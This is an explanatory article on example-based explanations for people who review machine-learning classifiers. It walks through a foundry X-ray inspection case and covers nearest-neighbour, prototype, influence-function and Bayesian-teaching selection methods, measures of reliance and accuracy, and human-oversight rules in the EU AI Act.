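# Example-based explanations for people who check machine-learning classifiers

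## A person checking a classifier with the help of examples

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or scans into diseased or clear. Developers build one from training data, which consists of cases that people have already classified. They adjust the program until its output matches those classifications as often as possible. In many workplaces, a reviewer sees the output and makes the final decision, either accepting or overruling it.

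An example-based explanation gives the reviewer labelled cases to judge by, usually from the training data, alongside the new one. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the approach as explaining a model through its training data instead of through the features it has learned. In the paper's example, a person can understand why a program classed an image as a cat by comparing it with similar cats and contrasting it with other animals. The main open question about these explanations is when a reviewer does better with examples from both the same class and other classes.

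### Castings under X-ray

When a foundry makes castings by pouring molten metal into moulds, gas bubbles or cracks can form inside the metal, and X-rays can reveal them. *InsightX Agent* (2025), which presents an AI system for this kind of inspection, notes that internal flaws can lead to catastrophic failures, and that reading the images by eye is laborious, subjective and dependent on the inspector's vigilance. Most research on automating the job treats it as a choice between two classes, defective and non-defective, according to the survey *Computer Vision on X-ray Data in Industrial Production and Security Applications* (2022). In the example below, "healthy" describes a casting without a fault and "anomalous" describes one with a fault.

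Suppose the foundry X-rays 1,000 castings, of which 50 are anomalous. The classifier catches 45 of them and also flags 95 healthy ones.

| | Classifier's label: anomalous | Classifier's label: healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous casting | 45 caught | 5 misses | 50 |
| Healthy casting | 95 false alarms | 855 correctly passed | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The classifier labels about 900 castings in 1,000 correctly. That 90% is nearly useless as a guide, since a program that labelled every casting healthy would score 95% and catch no faults. Someone looking at a flag needs to know how often flags are right, which is 45 times in 140, or 32%. The label "healthy" is right 855 times in 860, or more than 99%. The classifier therefore deserves much more trust when it passes a casting than when it flags one.

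The rarity of anomalies explains most of the gap. The classifier wrongly flags only one healthy casting in ten, but healthy castings outnumber anomalous ones nineteen to one. Anomalies are often even rarer on real production lines. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, write that the anomaly rate in mass manufacturing is often under 1%, and list a public dataset from a Bosch production line at 0.6%. If only 10 of the 1,000 castings were anomalous and the classifier made errors at the same rates, it would raise 108 flags, and 9 of them would be correct.

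The word "label" covers both the class that people gave a training case and the class that the classifier gives a new one, and either can be wrong. García Pérez, Gómez Silva and de la Escalera Hueso (2022) point out in *Automated Defect Recognition of Castings defects using Neural Networks* that two experts may disagree about the same radiograph. The closest real parallel to the foundry is the classifier for X-ray tomography of ceramic aerospace parts in *Interpretable Computer Vision for Defect Detection in X-ray Tomography* (Peña Corredor, Lesseur and colleagues, 2026). The team's experts agreed so poorly on where faint, line-like defects began and ended that the team stopped outlining defects and instead labelled small square patches as defect or non-defect. The label on a training example shown to a reviewer therefore records someone's earlier judgement, which may have been hard to make.

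A classifier usually bases its label on a score that rises as the case looks more anomalous. The developer picks a threshold, and every case that scores above it gets the label "anomalous". A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. Wheat and colleagues prefer detectors that output scores because of this trade-off, since the harm from each error varies so much: a missed bacterium in food can put a customer in hospital, while a missed paint bubble only disappoints the customer. False alarms bring waste, downtime and "alarm fatigue", a loss of trust in the system. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) also lists damage to operator confidence among the effects of excessive false rejects. A score of 0.81 comes close to meaning an 81% chance of a fault only after calibration, in which the developer corrects the scores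 against cases with known answers.

### What the reviewer can do with each label

When the classifier flags a casting, the reviewer can accept the flag and scrap the casting, or overrule the flag and let the casting through. Accepting all 140 flags would scrap 95 sound castings, but overruling too freely would ship some of the 45 faulty ones.

Often no one reviews the castings labelled "healthy". Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, describe this practice in circuit board production. An optical inspection machine checks the soldering. Boards that pass move straight to the next step, and boards that fail go to manual inspection, where the operator finds that many of them are fine. If the foundry works the same way, the 5 faulty castings that the classifier missed will ship, however good the explanations on the reviewer's screen are. Finding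 them would mean searching 860 images. Pfab and Rothering call a defective board that software wrongly clears a "slip". For a program meant to reduce the operators' work, they allow slips on at most 1% of defective boards, while the castings classifier misses 10% of the anomalous parts.

Appropriate reliance means following the classifier when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Ideally, then, a reviewer would accept 45 of the 140 flags and reject 95. Over-reliance means accepting the classifier's answer when it is wrong. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. False priming is a narrower term for an error that the reviewer would not have made without a wrong output or examples chosen to fit it. Showing that false priming has occurred requires comparing reviewers' decisions with those people make without the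 output or the examples.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates monitoring a system from intervening in it. It treats monitoring as a signal detection task, where people look for cues that something is wrong. A poor interface can hide those cues or show them too briefly. An "overrule" button lets people intervene but doesn't help them monitor, so the rest of the screen has to supply the cues.

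### Three screens for one flagged casting

One of the 140 is a bracket with a dark mark near its edge and a score of 0.81. On a conventional radiograph, places with less metal look darker, so the mark could be a gas pore or a spot where the bracket is thin by design.

A label-only screen shows the X-ray image and the word "anomalous", perhaps with the score. The reviewer can only inspect the image from scratch or trust the label, because the screen shows nothing else that would help them check it.

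A second design adds supporting examples, which come only from the class the classifier predicted. For the bracket, these might be three training castings labeled "anomalous", each with a dark mark near an edge. If they look nothing like the bracket, the reviewer has a reason to doubt the flag. A resemblance is weaker evidence for the flag than it seems, because healthy castings might look just as similar and the screen shows none.

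Contrastive examples come from the predicted class and at least one other. The screen now shows the three anomalous castings and three healthy ones that also have dark marks near an edge, caused by the part's shape. The reviewer can ask whether the mark looks more like a pore or more like a thin section, instead of only whether it looks like a pore. The alternative answer in such a comparison is called the foil, and with two classes the only foil for "anomalous" is "healthy". However, the reviewer has to study six images instead of three, and persuasive healthy examples could lead someone to overrule a correct flag.

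Software commonly picks the examples by similarity. It represents each case as an embedding, a list of numbers, and uses the distance between two lists to measure how alike the cases are. The nearest neighbour is the training case closest to the new one, and the nearest unlike neighbour is the closest training case from a class other than the one the classifier predicted.

Peña Corredor and colleagues found that healthy ceramic parts that resemble faulty ones are a practical problem. In the embedding, healthy patches at the edge of a part lay further from plain healthy material than patches of empty air did, and an early version of the classifier put these edge patches on the defect side. The team fixed this by giving healthy edges their own category. Their final classifier compares every patch with six prototypes, which are reference points in the embedding that the researchers can illustrate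 with real training patches. Three prototypes stand for healthy or empty regions and three for defects, so they could be used to build a contrastive screen. This classifier was 95.7% accurate, only slightly below the 95.9% of an ordinary network. Those figures are for the classifier working alone and don't measure how accurately an inspector decides with the prototypes in view.

Other explanations describe only the case being checked. A heat map colours the regions of an image that contributed most to the output. Feature scores rate how much each measured property of the case, such as brightness or wall thickness, contributed. On the bracket, a heat map would probably highlight the dark mark, which the reviewer had already noticed, without showing what the mark is. Peña Corredor and colleagues similarly object that heat maps do not break a decision down into types of defect an inspector would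 recognise.

*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN (2022–2025), cites Google's Vertex AI as one of the commercial tools that offer both feature-based and example-based explanations. The guidebook also warns that operators, unlike designers, often do not see the AI model and the explanation as separate things. If so, a reviewer may take well-matched examples as a sign that the classifier is right, when they show only that the search for similar cases worked.

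### Why a person has to check

With two flags in three false, the foundry has a commercial reason to keep a reviewer. For some systems the law will add another. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, makes human oversight a design requirement for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider, meaning the company that develops it, must supply it in a way that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

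- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

For the castings reviewer, this would mean at least knowing how often flags are wrong and having a real power to reject them. Examples could help the reviewer interpret the flags, but the Article does not require them, and it sets no limit on how often an overseer may be wrong. Its provision on automation bias is fairly modest, since a reviewer can be aware of a bias and still have it. The provider shares responsibility with the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The legal analysis *Automation Bias in the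 AI Act* (2025) points to Article 26(2), which requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. The analysis adds that automation bias results partly from the design and partly from organisational and motivational causes, which the deployer controls.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI tied to the product safety laws in Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards as one reason for the postponement.

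A castings classifier may not come under Article 14. One way a system can be classed as high-risk is as a "safety component". According to the amending regulation, a system has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Systems that serve solely "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations" fall outside the definition. Software that looks for blemishes on door handles therefore seems to be excluded, while software meant to keep cracked brake parts off the road comes much closer to the definition.

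### What people do when someone asks them to oversee

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which twelve people checked a system that graded student tests. The participants were psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience, and the researchers told them that university rules required a human to check the automatic grades. Each group received two exercises with 41 answers each, the points that OpenAI's o4-mini model had given, and a sample solution. They had 20 minutes for both exercises, or less than 15 seconds an answer.

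Most of them started by grading every test themselves and comparing their result with the AI's. All four groups later judged this inefficient. One participant said that "you still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything" and then make the comparison as well. Some felt they were doing extra work, and others felt useless or bored.

On reflection, the groups preferred to check only some answers: those with zero or full points, unusual ones on which they expected the AI to do worse, or those from students who might fail because of a grading error. When they sketched their own interfaces on paper, every group added a way to sort or group the answers, and three asked for confidence scores or similar signs of certainty. Two groups deliberately left out an accept-or-reject decision for each test. One participant had noticed that the layout of the answers alone brought back old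 grading habits.

The study had a small sample of twelve people, all new to AI grading, and it describes how they approached the task without counting the AI errors they caught. Still, it is easy to imagine the same pattern in the foundry, where a reviewer with a label-only screen who reads all 140 images from scratch would stay independent of the classifier but save no time. One workshop participant thought that the shift from grading to overseeing would have been easier with more information about the system. Examples can provide some of that information, although the reviewer then depends on cases the software picked.

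## How the examples are chosen from the training data

The simplest way to find examples for the flagged bracket is to look up the training castings most like it. The software does this in five steps:

1. Run the bracket's X-ray image through the classifier and record its embedding, often the numbers in the network's last layer before the output.
2. Measure the distance from this embedding to the embedding of every training casting.
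3. Filter by class. For supporting examples, keep only the castings labelled "anomalous". For contrastive examples, make a separate list for each class.
4. Rank each list from nearest to farthest.
5. Display the first few images from each list with their labels.

Write $e(x)$ for the embedding of the new case $x$, $\hat y$ for the class the classifier predicted, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ for a training case and its label. The nearest neighbour (NN) and the nearest unlike neighbour (NUN) are then

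$$\mathrm{NN}(x)=\arg\min_{i}\ \lVert e(x)-e(x_i)\rVert$$

$$\mathrm{NUN}(x)=\arg\min_{i:\ y_i\neq\hat y}\ \lVert e(x)-e(x_i)\rVert$$

where "arg min" means the training case that makes the distance smallest. The nearest supporting example comes from the same formula with the condition $y_i=\hat y$.

This example uses embeddings of two numbers to show how the search works, although real embeddings can contain thousands. Suppose the new case lies at (2,2), the classifier labels it "anomalous", and the training data contain four cases. The table lists each training case's ordinary distance from the new case and two other common measures of their similarity.

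| Training case | Label | Distance (lower is closer) | Cosine similarity (higher is closer) | Dot product (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | healthy | 1.00 | 0.95 | 6 |
| (4,4) | healthy | 2.83 | 1.00 | 16 |
| (3,3) | anomalous | 1.41 | 1.00 | 12 |
| (2,5) | anomalous | 3.00 | 0.92 | 14 |

A screen with one supporting example shows the anomalous case at (3,3), which is 1.41 from the case under review. The healthy case at (1,2) is closer, at 1.0, but the class filter has removed it, so the reviewer sees it only if the screen shows both classes. The classifier could still be right, because a neural network uses a learned boundary between the classes, not a majority vote of the nearest cases. But two of the three nearest cases are healthy, and a reviewer who sees only supporting examples can't tell.

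### What counts as near

The measures in the other two columns would select different cases to show. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two embeddings, so (3,3) and (4,4) both match the new case perfectly, and (4,4) replaces (1,2) as the healthy example. The dot product multiplies corresponding numbers and adds the results, which favours embeddings with large values. It picks (2,5) as the most similar anomaly, although that case is the farthest of the four from the new case.

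*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compares 14 similarity measures. One of its tests requires the most similar training case to belong to the class the model predicted. On average, distance between raw inputs passed about 62% of the time, distance between last-layer embeddings 88%, and the dot product of the same embeddings 58%. Cosine similarity of gradients did best, at 99.6%. A gradient records how training on a case would change each of the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Under this measure, two cases are similar if training on them would change the parameters in the same direction.

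The worked example fails this test because its nearest neighbour is healthy but the prediction is "anomalous". Hanawa and colleagues regard such a result as a defect in the measure, arguing that an explanation like "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" looks wrong and may lead people to ignore a model that is right. That concern is reasonable for an accurate classifier, but two in three of the foundry's flags are false. When a healthy casting lies closer to the flagged one than any anomalous casting does, it is useful evidence for a reviewer, and a measure that always passes the test would never rank it first.

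*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) uses cosine similarity to match each image of a teapot with the most similar vase. It searches test images instead of training data, and includes only those that the classifier labels correctly. Excluding the classifier's errors makes the examples cleaner, but it would also hide from a foundry reviewer the healthy castings that the classifier tends to flag by mistake. Those may be the most useful examples to see beside a doubtful flag.

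### Twin systems

Plain distance gives every number in the embedding equal weight, though the classifier may hardly use some of them. A twin system corrects for this. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) defines it as a neural network paired with a separate nearest-neighbour search over the same data. The network makes the predictions, and the search uses weights taken from the network to find training examples that explain them. The idea had been around for more than 25 years under other names, but the paper found only a few earlier studies that seriously examined which weights work best.

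*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by comparing contributions. A contribution is a number in the embedding multiplied by the weight of its connection to the predicted class. Suppose that in the worked example the connections to "anomalous" have weights of 1 for the first number and 0.1 for the second. The new case becomes (2, 0.2) and the anomalous case at (2, 5) becomes (2, 0.5), only 0.3 away. That case was the farthest of the four and is now the nearest, because it differs from the new case only in a number that barely affects the prediction.

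According to Keane and colleagues, this weighting tends to find neighbours that the network puts in the same class as the new case, for similar reasons. In one of their illustrations, a network misreads a handwritten 6 as a 1, and the twin retrieves a training image of a 1 that looks much like the 6. Someone who can read the digit sees at once how the network made the mistake. If the network wrongly flagged the bracket as faulty, the same search would retrieve a convincing look-alike, and a reviewer who could not tell whether the bracket was faulty would not see the mistake so readily.

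Native Guide, a method that Keane and colleagues describe, also uses the nearest unlike neighbour. To explain why a network classed a heartbeat recording as normal, it takes the nearest abnormal recording, alters the stretch of the signal that best separates the classes, and presents the result. The altered recording stays close to real data but is partly synthetic, so it no longer has a label that a person gave to a real patient's recording.

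### Prototypes and criticisms

Nearest-neighbour methods choose the training cases most similar to the new case. Prototypes are typical cases that summarise a whole dataset or class, so a reviewer could see the same ones beside every flag. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) lists several ways to find prototypes, including clustering methods such as k-medoids, whose cluster centres are actual cases.

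Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argued that prototypes alone rarely convey the complexity of a dataset. Their method, MMD-critic, adds "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. It relies on a kernel $k$, a similarity score that is highest for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they grow apart. For $n$ training cases $x$ and $m$ prototypes $z$, MMD-critic chooses the prototypes that minimise the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

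$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,z_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)$$

The first term penalises prototypes that repeat one another. The middle term rewards prototypes that resemble many training cases, and the last doesn't depend on which prototypes are chosen. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes a program that starts with an empty list and keeps adding whichever case lowers the total most. Under certain conditions on the kernel, this shortcut achieves at least 63% of the best possible score.

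The formula can favor leaving out rare cases. For example, a set of ten castings might contain nine healthy ones that look alike and one anomalous one that looks different, with a similarity of 1 within the healthy group and 0 between the groups. A single healthy prototype gives a discrepancy of 0.02. Adding the anomalous casting as a second prototype raises it to 0.32, because half the summary would then represent a tenth of the data. A foundry that wants anomalous prototypes therefore has to run the search separately within each class.

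The program finds criticisms by comparing each case's average similarity to the data with its average similarity to the prototypes. It picks the cases where the two differ most, and a further term keeps the picks varied. On photographs of dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. For healthy castings, the prototypes would probably be plain, solid parts, and a bracket with a thin, dark edge could be a criticism. The reviewer with the flagged bracket would find that picture more useful than the prototypes.

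There is little evidence that criticisms help people. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides for a reading group, reproduces the original paper's pilot study, in which four men assigned new animal photos to one of six groups. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with randomly chosen images and 56% with all the images. With four people and standard deviations of 20 to 41 percentage points, the difference between the first two figures could easily be due to chance. The men were faster with prototypes alone, taking about 1.0 minutes a question, compared with 1.4 when they also had criticisms.

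*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) tested the idea on people again. MMD-critic's prototypes and criticisms together scored 50.6, below the 53.2 for its prototypes alone. The paper's own selector scored highest, at 57.1. It makes small, deliberate changes to each image to try to fool the network, then uses the images that still don't fool it after ten rounds as prototypes and those that fool it after one as criticisms. Researchers still use MMD-critic, however. *TraNCE* (2025) applies it to find training images that typify a visual concept a network has learned.

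### Influence functions

A training case can affect a prediction without resembling the new case. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a prediction would change if one training case had been missing. Retraining the classifier without each case in turn would answer the question directly, but 1,000 training castings would require 1,000 retrainings. An influence function estimates the answer from the finished classifier:

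$$I(z,z_t)=\nabla L(z_t)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is the training case and $z_t$ is the new case with its predicted label. The loss $L$ measures how badly the classifier fits a case, and $\nabla L$ is its gradient. The matrix $H$ describes how the average training loss curves as the parameters change, which determines how strongly the other training cases would resist the removal of this one. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) puts the result in plain terms. Removing a training case with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and removing one with a negative score should raise it. (Koh and Liang's original formula has the opposite sign, because it measures the effect on the loss of giving a case more weight.)

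Computing $H$ directly takes too much computation for large networks, so Koh and Liang used a faster approximation. For a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits trained on 55,000 images, their estimates closely matched the results of retraining. Neural networks break some of the method's mathematical assumptions, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that one group found the scores fragile in deep networks, while a later group found them more robust but sometimes unrelated in meaning to the case being explained.

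Influence also differs from similarity because it gives more weight to training cases that the classifier fits badly. In the linear classifier, a case's influence is proportional to one minus the probability the model assigns to its label. A casting whose label has a probability of 99% gets a factor of 0.01. One whose label has a probability of only 10%, perhaps because someone mislabelled it, gets 0.9, which is 90 times as much. A training case can also lower the probability of its own label for another case. Koh and Liang show a training image of a 7 that made the model less likely to recognise another 7, because the model treated the two images as very different.

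### Supporting and opposing cases in AIDE

AIDE sorts influential training cases by their label and by the direction in which they push the prediction. For a casting that the classifier calls "anomalous", this gives four groups:

| Training casting's label | Pushes towards "anomalous" | Pushes towards "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | Support: the new casting resembles these | Oppose by contrast: it doesn't look like these, so it may not be anomalous |
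| Healthy | Support by contrast: if it looked more like these, it would be healthy | Oppose: it resembles these, so the label may be wrong |

Here, "support" means the effect on the prediction, so a healthy casting can support the label "anomalous". Within each group, AIDE keeps only cases with unusually strong influence. It then selects a few that balance influence, similarity to the new case and variety. In the experiments, similarity had a weight of 0.8 and influence 0.2, which kept out strange cases that influence nearly every prediction.

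Nematov and colleagues give an example of what the opposing groups can reveal. A classifier had labelled a photo of a fish "dog". The supporting photos all showed dogs with people, and the opposing photos all showed fish with people. The classifier had apparently learned to associate people with dogs. Other fish photos that it got wrong also contained people, which fits this explanation. The supporting photos alone would have shown people with dogs, but not that fish photos with people counted against the label "dog".

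AIDE chooses which groups to display based on the user's intent. For a correct prediction it shows both supporting groups, for an ambiguous one it shows "support" and "oppose", and for a wrong one it shows all four. This works for a developer who knows the true answer. A reviewer in the foundry is still trying to find out whether the flag is correct, so they would have to assume the answer to choose a display. A reviewer who wrongly trusted a flag would choose the "correct prediction" display and not see the opposing cases. Showing "support" and "oppose" by default would avoid this.

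The user study had 33 volunteers, ranging from master's students to professors. All of them agreed that contrast improved their understanding of the predictions. Among the more expert participants, 88% agreed that the explanation of a wrong prediction helped, compared with 67% of the others. The researchers left out a comparison with other methods because they feared that participants would guess which one they were supposed to prefer. The study collected opinions of AIDE alone and did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

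### Bayesian teaching

Bayesian teaching selects examples by simulating the person who will see them. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, used a computer model as a stand-in for the learner. The program looks for the set of examples most likely to lead this simulated learner to the same label as the classifier. With examples $\tau_{\hat y}$ from the predicted class and $\tau_{y}$ from the alternative, the probability that the learner agrees is

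$$f_L=\frac{f(x\mid\tau_{\hat y})}{f(x\mid\tau_{\hat y})+f(x\mid\tau_{y})}$$

where $f(x\mid\tau)$ measures how well the new case fits the class from which the examples come.

The formula uses examples from both classes, but the choice can still be unbalanced. For the four training cases discussed earlier, we can assume for simplicity that fit falls with distance $d$ as $e^{-d^2}$. Showing the anomalous case at (3,3) with the healthy one at (1,2) then gives a probability of agreement of only 0.27. Replacing that healthy case with the distant one at (4,4) raises the probability to more than 0.99. A program that maximised agreement would therefore show one example of each class but leave out the healthy case closest to the new one. If the flag were false, the examples would seem to offer a contrast while steering the person checking it towards the wrong answer.

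In the experiment, 631 people recruited online each saw 150 images and guessed which of two categories, such as barn or flagpole, a "robot" would choose for each. The classifier was wrong on 100 of the 150, close to the foundry's share of false flags. Participants received no feedback. Depending on the condition, they saw either no examples or two from each category, with or without heat maps. "Helpful" sets of examples gave the simulated learner more than an 80% chance of matching the classifier. The "random" sets were spread evenly over the whole range of helpfulness.

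When the classifier was right, people who saw helpful examples had roughly twice the odds of correctly predicting its answer as people who saw random ones. When it was wrong, the choice of examples made no significant difference. Having examples also made no significant difference compared with having none, whether the classifier was right or wrong. Yang and colleagues conclude that examples need careful selection to be useful. The gap between helpful and random examples may partly reflect harm from the random sets, since about half of them would have pointed the simulated learner to the other category.

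People without any explanation predicted 85% of the classifier's right answers but only 33% of its errors. They mostly assumed that the classifier would give the same answer they would, which the researchers call belief projection. With both helpful examples and heat maps, participants predicted 44% of the errors, but only 79% of the right answers. The heat maps seem to account for the gain, because across the whole experiment they improved predictions of errors and examples did not. Examples helped most when the classifier was right and the categories were unfamiliar, such as two similar breeds of terrier.

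Participants predicted the classifier's label, whereas a reviewer has to judge whether the label is correct. When the classifier was wrong, a participant who chose its label might have foreseen the mistake or might have believed the label, and both counted as successes. The results therefore show that careful selection of examples can make a classifier more predictable, but not that it helps reviewers catch errors.

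### The same odd cases again and again

Influence functions give weight to badly fitted cases, which causes a problem in practice. Nematov and colleagues found that some selectors returned class outliers, meaning ambiguous or mislabelled training cases with high loss, for many unrelated images. They tested four methods on photos of dogs and fish. With five examples per explanation, ordinary influence functions chose examples whose average similarity to the new photo was only 0.52. The overlap between the example sets for two random photos was 0.14, on a scale from 0 (no shared examples) to 1 (identical sets).

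A variant called relative influence penalises training cases that affect the model as a whole. It raised the average similarity to 0.76 and cut the overlap to 0.03. But it did badly on a test in which the researchers planted labelling rules in a set of text messages and checked whether each method's examples revealed them. One rule labelled French messages as spam, with some deliberate exceptions. Ordinary influence functions scored 0.80 on this kind of test, while relative influence scored only 0.30 because its penalty removed the messages that revealed the rule, which were ambiguous and had high loss. An odd training case is a poor example for most new cases, but it can be the best available for a new case that is odd in the same way.

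AIDE keeps an outlier only when it resembles the new case. Nematov and colleagues report a score of 0.99 for AIDE and 0.59 for relative influence for examples that followed the French rule. For the exceptions, AIDE scored 0.90 and relative influence scored 0.25.

Choosing examples by similarity does not protect against wrong labels. If someone missed a pore in a training casting and labelled the casting "healthy", a nearest-neighbour search would return it as the closest healthy example for many brackets with a similar pore. The reviewer would see a "healthy" part with the same dark mark and might overrule a correct flag. Conversely, a sound casting mislabelled "anomalous" would, as a supporting example, make false flags on similar sound parts seem more credible. A foundry could reduce both risks by having a second inspector check the castings shown most often as examples.

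### Similarity that people do not see

The computer's measure of how similar two castings are may not match the reviewer's judgment. Nematov and colleagues found that their similarity measure did not always reflect how close two images were in image classification. In the study of teapots and vases, the method finds the most similar vase for a teapot, then lists the internal features, or "concepts", that appear in only one of the two images. The median list had about 17 entries among the most relevant concepts and about 100 among the least relevant. A reviewer who sees only the two pictures has to guess which of these differences mattered to the classifier.

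People sometimes see the similarity between examples but miss the difference that matters. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, illustrate this with handwritten numerals in Kannada, a script used in southern India. They show three handwritten symbols beside the printed numeral for 3, and a reader who doesn't know the script can hardly tell which of the three is a different numeral. An English reader can easily tell a looped 2 from an 8. A new inspector could have the same difficulty with pores and thin sections, and a nearest unlike neighbour would be especially hard to interpret because software picks it for its similarity. Developers can respond by training embeddings to match human judgements of similarity or by choosing examples to suit the user's expertise.

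### Neighbours that were not the reason

A similar training case may look right to the reviewer but have had little to do with the classifier's answer. Hanawa and colleagues tested selection methods for this problem by comparing how each ranked the training cases for the trained model and for one with random parameters. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the method's examples can't explain what the trained model learned. Distance between raw inputs fails because it ignores the model. Distance and cosine similarity in the last layer passed, as did all five gradient-based measures, including influence functions.

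Cosine similarity over all the network's layers failed, yet it did well on the tests of whether examples would look sensible to users. Its top example belonged to the predicted class 87% of the time. It found examples of the same subtype 74% of the time, compared with 64% for last-layer cosine similarity. A developer who judged selectors only by how convincing their examples looked could easily choose this one, and reviewers would then see plausible examples that reveal little about the classifier.

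Passing the randomisation test shows only that a measure's examples depend on the trained model. An ordinary network does not look up those examples when it processes a new casting. Some selection methods do not examine the network being explained. Datamodels, one of the methods AIDE was compared with, estimates the importance of training cases by training many other models on parts of the data. Nematov and colleagues found that for mislabelled or ambiguous cases it sometimes explained the opposite label, and that about 20% of the other models predicted a different class from the model being explained.

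An example can still help a reviewer even if it isn't the reason for the classifier's answer. A healthy casting with the same dark mark is evidence about the bracket, whatever the network computed. But if the examples are introduced on the screen with a word such as "because", the reviewer may mistake them for an account of how the classifier reached its answer.

### Few and varied anomalies

Anomalies are a problem for every selector because they are so rare. At the 0.6% rate of the Bosch production line, 1,000 training castings would include about six anomalous ones. A screen that shows three supporting examples with each flag would show half of these each time, and the reviewer would soon memorize them.

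The few anomalies may also have little in common, since a gas pore does not look like a crack. In another test, Hanawa and colleagues merged the classes of existing datasets at random into two large ones, trained models on the merged labels, and checked whether the most similar training case came from the same original class as the new one. With the best measure, it did 75% of the time. If that measure did no better on castings, about one in four correctly flagged pores would appear beside a different kind of fault, and the reviewer might reject the flag because the example looked irrelevant.

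Unequal class sizes also distort contrastive screens. Suppose the training data contain 950 healthy and 50 anomalous castings, with both groups scattered evenly over the same area in a two-dimensional embedding. On average, the nearest anomalous casting would be about 4.4 times as far from a new case as the nearest healthy one, because there are 19 times as many healthy castings. The effect shrinks in embeddings with more dimensions, but being closer to a healthy example still does not prove that a casting is healthy. A screen that shows distances needs to correct for this effect or at least warn reviewers about it.

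Davidson, Kennedy and Ravi (2025), in *CXAD*, propose explaining anomaly detectors by contrasting the anomalies as a group with the normal cases, instead of looking for a match to each case. They argue that most explanation methods try to show why a case belongs to a category, whereas a detector picks out anomalies because they differ from the normal cases. Their method works with any detector and aims to show what the detector treats as normal or abnormal in general.

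CXAD has three versions. Two of them, the contrastive and "strongly contrastive" explanations, have exact algorithms that run in linear or polynomial time, so their running time grows manageably with the amount of data. The third looks for several strong contrasts at once and suits data with many types of anomaly, such as pores and cracks in foundry castings. Davidson and colleagues prove that this version is computationally intractable, so they solve it with integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique that can be slow on large problems. They demonstrate the approach on data where the right explanations are clear or well known: celebrity faces, hateful language and COMPAS, a dataset common in fairness research.

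In the foundry, a group contrast might show that the castings the classifier flags tend to have dark marks near an edge and the ones it passes do not. An inspector who knows that many sound brackets are thin at the edge would have reason to distrust flags on castings with these marks. The contrast cannot show whether a particular bracket has a pore, so the inspector would still need individual castings for comparison.

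## How performance, trust and false priming are measured

Adding examples to the screen can change how much a reviewer trusts the classifier, how often they accept its labels and how many of their final decisions are correct. One of these can rise while another falls, so an experiment that measures only one can make a harmful screen look helpful.

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Reliance is what people do with the advice, and it can differ from trust. Someone may distrust a bank adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option, or trust an adviser in general but reject one recommendation. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct.

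Suppose the foundry's reviewer, using a label-only screen, accepts 60 of the 140 flags, and 40 of those castings are faulty. The reviewer also rejects 75 false alarms, so 115 of the 140 decisions (82%) are correct. The foundry then adds persuasive supporting examples. The reviewer reports more trust and accepts 100 flags, of which 43 are correct. Reliance rises from 43% to 71%, but accuracy falls to 58%, because the reviewer catches only three more faults and scraps 37 more sound castings.

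Recent data suggest that people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system only weakly predict how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the two measures were positively correlated at 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often participants followed the AI's recommendations. Participants who made more use of the evidence behind the recommendations tended to report relying on the AI less.

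### Judging before and after the advice

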